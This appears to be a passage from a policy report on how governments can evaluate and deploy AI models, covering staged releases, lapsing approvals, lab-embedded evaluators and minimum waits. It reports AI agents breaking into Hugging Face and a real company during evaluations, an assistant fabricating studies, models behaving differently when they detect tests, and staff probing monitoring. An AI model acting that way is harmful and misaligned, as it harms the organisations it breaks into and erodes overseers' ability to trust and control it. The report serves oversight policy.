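The result overstates what an ordinary user could do. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its assessment of that model to June 26. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which earlier tests could not rule out. An agency that relied on a June evaluation would have been badly wrong about OpenAI's models by early September.

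Forecasts also become outdated. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete doubled every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and that newer models then exceeded that trend too. Over a year, task length would grow about threefold at the November rate and nearly sixfold at the February rate.

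Even an evaluation of an unchanged model needs an expiry date, because the model can become more dangerous as users find better prompts, connect it to better tools and give it more computing time.

### Release to fewer people, or for fewer tasks

If the deadline requires only that a model be in use, an agency can meet it with a thousand users instead of a million. A thousand people who each ask ten questions a day produce 30,000 uses in three days, as many as the formula requires for 1 in 10,000. These uses are also real work, so they resemble later use more closely than a test does. A common fault would reach the first thousand users, but the agency could correct it before giving the other 999,000 access.

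Estimating a failure rate from user reports works only if users notice the failures. FDA staff caught the Elsa assistant making up studies, but a user who trusts a false citation doesn't report it. If users report one failure in ten, 30,000 uses without a report show only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. The agency could check a random sample of answers itself, which takes staff but gives a much better estimate.

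The first users may also be unrepresentative, since volunteers tend to know the technology better than later users. An agency can reduce this problem by choosing the first users at random from the offices that will eventually use the model.

Limiting the number of users does little when one failure can do great harm. A single agent with internet access can attack a real company, as AISI's July incident showed. For such systems, the agency should limit what the model may do and add permissions as evidence accumulates. It could, for example, first let the model draft and search but not send messages or run commands. The agent levels a working group proposed for the Genesis Mission follow the same idea.

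A small release can also grow without any decision to expand it. The Pentagon raised its low-rate production limit for the F-35 from 465 jets to 968 while the tests were still running. An agency would need to set the limit before the release and require test results before raising it. Otherwise, a manager with a usage target has a strong incentive to let it rise.

### Approvals that lapse with each update

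An agency could approve one version of a model, along with its instructions, tools and safeguards, and have the approval expire when any of these changes. The supplier would then want a quick retest, because it couldn't deliver the new version without one. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires more testing after a change, but it covers few AI systems.

The main difficulty is the amount of work. The Pentagon could receive 32 new models a year, about twice the rate at which AISI has studied frontier systems. METR lists nine assessments for 2025. Testers who have to renew 32 approvals a year may start signing them out of habit, which would be worse than doing a few careful evaluations because the signed approvals would look like evidence of testing.

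Strict lapsing could also make systems less safe. If a supplier found a security hole, the repaired version would have to wait for approval while the old one stayed exposed.

The agency could deal with much of this by matching each retest to the size of the change. It could rerun a fixed set of automated tests after every update, and do a full evaluation only if the results differed by more than a set amount or the supplier had trained a new model. It could approve urgent security repairs immediately and test them within a fixed number of days. The supplier shouldn't decide which changes count as small, because it has an interest in the outcome.

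Users also need a model to work with while testers finish evaluating the new one. The simplest option is to keep the old version running, but suppliers retire old models, so the contract would have to require them to keep each version available for a few months after releasing its successor.

### Tests that are ready before the model

Zero Energy took five months to build and a few hours to run. An agency can't build a test within a month of receiving a model, but it can get results in days if the test is already built. The cost per model also falls, since the agency can use the same test on every supplier's models.

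A finished test can become useless just as quickly. Once every new model beats Zero Energy, the test can no longer show which model is more capable or by how much. Irregular's challenges are less exposed to this problem because their Elite tier is still unsolved. But a test hard enough to last may also be too hard for every current model, in which case it reveals little about them. A useful set of tests needs a range of difficulty and a budget for replacing the parts that models have mastered.

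Developers may also train their models on tests they have seen, sometimes by accident, when the questions end up on the public internet. Evaluators can keep some tests private and rotate them, though keeping tests private makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

No laboratory or institute will prepare every test a government needs. AISI can measure whether a model can break into a network, but only the military can test whether tired operators catch a wrong target on a list. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

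### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators have usually seen a model shortly before its release, though sometimes earlier. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final candidates, yet METR still ran short of time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model is too late. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, and Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than the stage a final test covers. Its other reasons are that a model can do damage inside the company before release, and that the risk depends partly on the company's own monitoring.

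In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators "employee-like" access (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*), and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge. Anthropic started with METR in October. OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026) quotes the terms, including those for METR and for Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

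| Evaluator and company | Size or length | What it examines | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Risks from the models and how Anthropic manages them | Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Redactions, and restricted talks with staff |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior | OpenAI approves the staff, and bars results on internal-only models |
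| METR at OpenAI | Not announced | Misbehavior during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and later its monitors | One training run at first |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Not announced | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Evaluators who have followed a model through training can report on it at release, which gives an agency with a thirty-day deadline a head start. They may also see faults that the finished model does not show when it detects a test.

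Critics doubt that the arrangements are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can end its access, and the two organizations are socially close. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It responds in part with a rule against taking payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce is accepting only computing, equipment and workspace for its pilot.

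Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that assessors in OpenAI's program have narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't cleared in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". Transluce agrees that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

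Mowshowitz's view that the program is welcome but falls short of the pledge seems fair. Apollo and Transluce can say publicly when OpenAI's limits affected their conclusions, so readers should at least learn how much the evaluators could see. The arrangements may also grow. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation capacity over five years.

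A more basic limit is that the evaluators can't stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Publication can still have an effect, as DOT&E's reports did for the Sergeant York. According to NPR, a recent METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research prompted calls for new regulation. But unlike DOT&E, which Congress created by law, these evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they examine.

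The evaluators' findings also apply to the laboratory's model, not to the agency's system, which has its own data, tools and users. An agency could require an evaluator's report before buying a model, then spend its own month testing the parts that nobody at the laboratory could test.

### A minimum wait

A minimum waiting period protects the testers' time, so if the engineers finish late, delivery comes later. In the truck example, a nine-month minimum would have pushed delivery from month 24 to month 29 and kept all 36 missions.

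*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a wait of this kind as one of five principles for a federal law. An AI company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human guidance. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version, which could grow longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

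Neither version would delay a government deployment, because both apply only to research on future models. Congress could apply the same idea to high-stakes government uses, but a 60-day wait would conflict with the Pentagon's 30-day target, so one of them would have to change.

The length of an evaluation period determines what evaluators can do. One METR staff member needed three weeks to attack part of Anthropic's monitoring, so that work would not fit into 14 days. Sixty days would be enough for Transluce's pilot at OpenAI but not for Apollo's. METR's study of four companies took 92 days from start to publication, slightly more than the maximum in Amodei's range.

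A waiting period also doesn't require anyone to test the model. A company could leave the model idle for 90 days and then go ahead, and a manager could treat the last day of the wait as the delivery date. The FDA's review deadlines have a better default, since reviewers can refuse a drug when time runs out. A waiting period for AI would work better if approval depended on test results and the wait only set the earliest date an official could approve the model.

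In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that the head of the company now winning the race shouldn't set its speed. This objection applies more to voluntary waits than to legally required ones. A voluntary wait is also hard to sustain because it puts the company at a disadvantage while its rivals carry on. Anthropic says it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" given that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

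A government that waits to adopt a new model goes without whatever that model does better than the one it already uses. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a wait of 60 to 90 days leaves an agency with models that handle tasks about a quarter to a third shorter than the newest ones can. The 4.7-month estimate comes from hacking tasks, and recent progress has been faster, so the gap in cyber defense could be larger. An agency that uses models to draft documents would probably not notice the gap.
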